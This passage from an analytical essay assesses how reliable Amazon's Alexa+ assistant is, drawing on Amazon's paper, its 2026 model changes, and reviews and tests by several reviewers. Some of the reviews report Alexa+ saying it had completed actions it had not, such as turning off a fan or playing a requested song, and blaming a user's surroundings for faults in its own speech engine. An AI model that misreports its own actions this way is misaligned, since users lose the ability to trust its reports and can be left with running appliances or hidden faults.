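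These scores are not error rates. An average of 0.71 could mean that the right film came first in 71% of searches and was missing from the top five in the rest, or that it came first in 22% and second in the other 78%. In the second case, someone browsing a screen would find the system quite usable, but someone who said "play it" would usually get the wrong film. The paper also doesn't give the number of requests behind each row, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller gain, from 0.58 to 0.65, is.

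An LLM judged the relevance of the results. Researchers compared its judgments with those of three human experts on 281 requests, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. The LLM scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.87 against the three experts, who scored between 0.83 and 0.88 against one another. This is good evidence that the LLM's judgments were sound, at least for requests like these.

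To prevent invented films, Amazon allows the LLM only to rank titles that the search has retrieved from the Fire TV catalogue, not to write its own. This should stop it from offering a film that doesn't exist, but it could still offer the wrong real film. The paper gives the example of a user who asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" when the film is *Jurassic World Rebirth*. An exact-match search may return a different real film with high confidence, and because that film is in the catalogue, nothing flags the mistake. Similarly, restricting a smart home model to the household's own lamps would stop it from inventing one, but it could still switch on the lamp in the wrong room.

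Age limits are enforced similarly, with software removing unsuitable films before the LLM ranks the rest, so the LLM can't put them back. But families rarely switch to a child's profile, so Alexa+ has to infer the limit from remarks such as "recommend something to watch with my 12-year-old". If it misses the remark, it won't apply the right filter. This may be one reason the safety score was no higher than 0.90, though the paper doesn't break down the remaining failures.

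### Changes in 2026

The basic design seems to have survived, but Amazon has been changing the mix of models to save money. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarised internal documents from late 2025 to early 2026, obtained by Business Insider. They described a shift from Claude towards Amazon's own models, with more caching and more "deterministic" responses to avoid unnecessary use of LLMs. Caching and deterministic responses could make Alexa+ more reliable for routine commands, as well as cheaper, but moving harder requests to a cheaper model could make it less reliable.

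In June, The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) reported that Alexa still relied heavily on Claude. Amazon was looking at OpenAI and other suppliers because a new contract would charge for Claude by the token from 2027. The AWS web page *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, online in July, still described routing requests among specialised models, with Nova and Claude available through Bedrock.

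In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was also dropping the Nova models Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas to concentrate on one new frontier model. Amazon would keep supporting the smaller Nova 2 Lite and the speech model Nova 2 Sonic (李, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*). In December it announced Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for software engineering and agentic work (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). While still at Amazon, Prasad told TechCrunch that Alexa+ already used "components" of Nova Sonic, the predecessor of Nova 2 Sonic (thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Amazon nova sonic ai conversational voice model reel*). It is unclear which other Nova models Alexa+ uses, so the effect of these changes on it is hard to judge.

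*Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant* (Tate, 2026) describes a project called Moonraker, meant to handle tasks with several steps more effectively. Android Authority gave the example "order me a ride and text my friend", and said the project could cost more than $100 million in GPUs (AI chips) in 2026 alone. Amazon had advertised a very similar pair of actions at the launch, a restaurant booking and a text message, which suggests that linked actions still needed work. If each half of the request takes four choices, and each choice is right 99% of the time, Alexa+ would get the whole request right about 92% of the time, and a mistaken ride or text message is not easy to undo.

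## How Alexa+ has performed since its release

Amazon kept Alexa+ in early access for about ten months, then opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Tens of millions of people had joined by then, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon Prime members get Alexa+ at no extra cost. Others can pay $19.99 a month or use a limited text version for free. Amazon (2025) updated its launch announcement in July 2026 to say that Alexa+ was also available to everyone in Canada, and in early access in Brazil, Mexico and six European countries.

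Alexa+ has many users, but most of the public evidence about its reliability comes from individual reviewers, each trying it in one home. These reviewers can show that a fault exists, but not how many households have it.

### Reviews during early access

The first reviews were mixed. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* found that Alexa+ could handle complex requests that the original Alexa couldn't, but that it had a poor memory and didn't finish every task. In July 2025 the reviewer for Fortune (2025) had trouble playing Spotify unless he named the Echo to play it on. Alexa+ also sometimes mistook a normal pause in his speech for the end of the conversation.

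Kevin Roose of the New York Times was harsher that August, in a review that The Star also ran as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* Roose had used Alexa for more than a decade, mostly for music, timers and the weather. Alexa+ handled some longer requests well, such as setting three kitchen timers from one sentence, and writing an itinerary for a day in San Diego and emailing it to him. But he found it "noticeably worse" than the original at some basic tasks. One morning it ignored a request to cancel an alarm, a task the original had handled hundreds of times.

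Alexa+ also got facts wrong. Roose asked it to look up the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, a product-review site, and add it to his Amazon cart. Alexa+ named an OXO grater as Wirecutter's choice, but the site recommends one from Cuisipro. Roose noticed the error before he ordered, but someone who trusted the answer would have bought the wrong grater and probably never found out.

Amazon's Daniel Rausch told Roose that an early internal version had taken more than 30 seconds to play a song. He said of the remaining flaws, "We've got some edges to sand," and expected Amazon to fix many of them soon. Roose also assumed that most would go away, but he switched his speakers back to the old Alexa in the meantime.

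The most detailed review of Alexa+'s smart home control appeared in The Verge in late September 2025. In *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it's not yet smart enough*, Tuohy described several months of use. She could ask Alexa+ in a single request to dim the lights, turn down the thermostat, lock the front door, switch off the upstairs lights and remind her about the rubbish, and it did all five. She had seen no hallucinations in her smart home, such as Alexa+ unlocking a door or turning up the heating unasked.

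Alexa+ was slower than the original, though, and some requests took up to 15 seconds. The long waits came with songs and weather reports. Lights and the thermostat responded quickly enough, which she put down to direct local connections.

She had more trouble with her bathroom fan, which the original Alexa would run for 15 minutes on request. Alexa+ sometimes told her it had to create a routine (a stored set of actions) and then didn't run it. At other times it answered "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent result.

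Alexa+ answered "Sure" when Tuohy asked it to turn off the fan, but didn't turn it off. Tuohy doesn't count this as a hallucination, and on a narrow definition it isn't one, because Alexa+ didn't invent a device or do anything she hadn't asked for. But its answer was close to a false report of a completed action. This failure wastes some electricity with a fan, but would be much worse with a heater.

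### A favourable review and a systematic test

Daniel Wroclawski got access to Alexa+ in October 2025 and described his first months with it in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*. He has more than 70 connected devices, and he liked the new assistant enough to stop moving them to another system. When he asked for "the light over the sink", Alexa+ identified the right one. When he said the bathroom was damp, it turned on the exhaust fan. It also understood his five-year-old son, whom the original Alexa had regularly failed to understand because he paused and repeated words.

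Wroclawski may have judged Alexa+ more favorably than Roose partly because his old Alexa had worked less well. Roose's did its few jobs well, but Wroclawski's had become so unreliable that he had started to abandon it a couple of years earlier.

He still ran into errors. Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a forecast snowstorm. For weeks it didn't recognise a motorised kitchen curtain, then suddenly it did. When he ordered an Uber, it got both his home address and the destination wrong, yet it gave the correct home address when he asked. Retrieving better data would not have fixed the home address error, because Alexa+ already had the right address available.

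The one systematic test with a stated sample came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. In February 2026, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news (*Risky AI*, 2026). They gave each assistant 60 prompts, three for each claim. One prompt asked whether the claim was true, another assumed that it was, and the third asked for a script presenting it as fact. Alexa+ never repeated a false claim, while Google's Gemini Live did so 14 times and OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice 13 times.

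This result is good but narrow. Even if the 60 prompts had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and 20 claims asked in three ways provide less evidence than 60 separate claims would. Blachez and colleagues also counted a refusal as a pass, although they note that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false. Amazon's Leila Rouhi credited the company's news partners and its guardrails, but the test can't show which mattered more.

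The original Alexa had a poor record on such questions. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that Alexa presented debunked claims as true and credited them to the organisations that had debunked them. The two investigations used different questions, so they don't measure the change between versions, but they suggest that Alexa+ is more reliable than the original on well-known falsehoods, even though the original generated far less of its own text.

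### David Pogue's 135 tasks

Alexa+ got its worst score in the summer of 2026, several months after its full US release, when the technology reviewer David Pogue gave it 135 tasks on a new Echo Show that Amazon had lent him. It got about half of them right. Pogue described the test in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, written under the name pogueman, and posted a video of the session on YouTube, where anyone can check it.

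Calendar requests worked flawlessly, and so did ordering an Uber. The failures he describes had several different causes.

| Kind of failure | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Invented facts | Menu buttons that don't exist in the Alexa app; four screen credits that Ryan Gosling doesn't have |
| False report of an action | Claimed to have created a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, then played the finale of *Company* |
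| Broken account links | Treated his Spotify account as a free one; didn't recognise his Ring and Audible subscriptions |
| Missing features | Couldn't send a text message or create a personalised song, though Amazon advertised both |
| Misunderstood requests | Took "ASAP" for a name and replied that it was not Shaq; offered videos about the Iran war to someone asking about bicycle valves |

Only the first two rows are clearly hallucinations, so his figure is not a hallucination rate.

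The categories also overlap. Pogue asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and got Wes Montgomery. When he complained, Alexa+ said "Take Five" was now playing but played Gerry Mulligan. On the next attempt, it played nothing and told him the song should be playing. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ had his Spotify account listed as free, and Spotify doesn't let free accounts request individual songs. Removing the account and adding it again solved the problem. The false reports had hidden an ordinary account-link fault that a plain error message could have explained in a sentence.

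"About half" is only a rough estimate of what other people would experience. With 135 tasks, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 135) ≈ 0.084). The real uncertainty is larger because the failures were not independent. For example, one bad Spotify link could make every song request fail.

His choice of tasks matters more than either of these. Pogue took many of them from Amazon's own page of "50+ things to try", which is a fair way to test the advertising but a poor guide to what people usually ask for. Suppose Alexa+ gets 95% of everyday requests right and 30% of unusual ones. It would succeed just under half the time for a tester whose list was 30% everyday requests, and 88.5% of the time in a household where 90% of requests were everyday ones. I have no evidence for those rates, but they show how the same assistant could get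 both scores.

At 20 requests a day, that household would still see two or three failures daily.

Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", but gave no figure for what a typical customer experiences. It did not dispute that the failures happened, and said it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others.

### Strange noises

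Another fault got a lot of attention in 2026, though it had little to do with truthfulness. In June, Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* (2026) reported that an Echo had made breathing and guttural sounds while counting aloud. When asked about the sounds, Alexa reportedly blamed the user's surroundings, but Amazon later traced them to its text-to-speech engine, which turns written output into a voice and had trouble with long sequences such as lists of numbers. Android Authority's *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026) reported in early July that a fix was on its way to customers.

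In the autumn, users reported a new fault in which Alexa got stuck on the syllable "la" and repeated it for several minutes. McNeal (2026) collected a month of these reports in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*. Amazon confirmed the fault in October and said it affected a small number of Alexa+ users. *Amazon Alexa+ und der seltsame „lalala“-Bug* (Schwuchow, 2026) reported that Amazon gave no cause and that the fault seems to occur only during a conversation. PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reported that Amazon had started releasing a fix but had not said when it would finish.

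After the episode in June, the speech engine is an obvious possible cause of the several minutes of "la la la", but a language model can also get stuck repeating itself, and the two faults would sound the same to a listener. Either way, this is a reliability fault rather than a hallucination, because the sounds made no factual claim.

### What Amazon's usage figures show

Amazon answers doubts about Alexa+ mostly with usage figures. At the US release in February 2026, it said people were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the original Alexa. In October, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more.

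The October figure is for "the new Alexa experiences," a loose phrase that may include more than the assistant on Echo devices, since Amazon also has a tool called Alexa for Shopping in its shopping app. Comparing the figure with the tens of millions who joined early access therefore can't show how fast Alexa+ has grown.

It is probably a good sign overall that people talk to Alexa+ more, because they tend to give up on a product that keeps failing them. Wroclawski says he now talks to his Echo speakers much more often. But if Amazon counts every exchange as use, failures also add to the total. Pogue spoke to Alexa+ five times about "Take Five" without hearing it, though a working assistant would have needed only one request. When he tried to order Thai food, he had to keep repeating that he wanted to use Grubhub.

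The share of customers who go back to the original Alexa would be more informative, since going back takes some effort. Neither announcement includes that share, or a satisfaction score to compare with the 4.57 out of 7 from the tests in 2024. Amazon told Pogue that feedback was "increasingly positive" but gave no numbers.

### Whether it has improved

Alexa+ can do more than it could in 2025. Grubhub was missing at the start of early access and still "coming soon" when Wroclawski wrote, but Pogue could order from it once he got past the repeated question. The addresses were wrong when Wroclawski used Uber through Alexa+, but the service worked for Pogue. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon released tools that let smart home brands connect more of their products' features. If manufacturers use them, the tools could help with the "surface-level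 integrations" Tuohy had complained of the year before.

When Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, it advertised texting a friend as a feature, but Pogue found that Alexa+ still couldn't do it in the summer of 2026.

It is harder to say whether the basic commands have become more dependable, because none of these reviewers ran the same tasks a year apart. The latest account, mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), published in November, is discouraging. In it, Martin Thalberg describes a week with the German early-access version. Lights seemed very slow to respond, and Alexa+ mixed up rooms and devices or didn't recognise them at all. When he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. He went back to the old Alexa, and said he preferred being told that it didn't know how to help to getting a wrong guess.

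In months of use, Tuohy had not seen an error like the one with the heating. This isn't evidence that Alexa+ got worse in between, because Thalberg used a newer version in another language with different devices, and his opinion piece doesn't count successes and failures. His article does show that Alexa+ was still taking wrong actions in late 2026, at least in Germany.

Improvement on longer tasks may depend on Moonraker, Amazon's project for requests with several steps. Android Authority reported that Amazon was testing it with more advanced Anthropic models, but that the rising cost of Alexa's AI models had alarmed some company leaders and that one proposal raised the possibility of delaying or scaling back the project.

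### Apple and Google

Apple had promised a similar upgrade to Siri and took longer to deliver it. 9to5Mac treated Roose's review as a reality check on the idea that Amazon had released what Apple had not. A year later, Pogue was still waiting for the AI version of Siri, which he expected on iPhones that autumn. By late October 2026, Mangalam (2026), in *Amazon unveils Alexa Home Map, letting you control your smart home*, thought new competition from Apple might have spurred Amazon's latest devices. Apple's delay suggests that such an upgrade is hard to build, but it doesn't show how often the finished product fails. The older Siri had no trouble with the kitchen curtain that Alexa+ took weeks to recognise.

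Google is the closer comparison because it also replaced a working home assistant with one built on LLMs. Forkast reported in August 2026 that Tuohy and her Verge colleague Nilay Patel found Gemini for Home slower than the Google Assistant it replaced. Forkast says Consumer Reports reached the same verdict on Alexa+, but this overstates the agreement. Wroclawski complained about the phone app, and he called the new voice controls perhaps his favourite part of the update. Tuohy, however, had also found Alexa+ slower than its predecessor. Since she noticed the same problem in both companies' products, Amazon's ageing software and rival divisions probably don't fully explain the delays.
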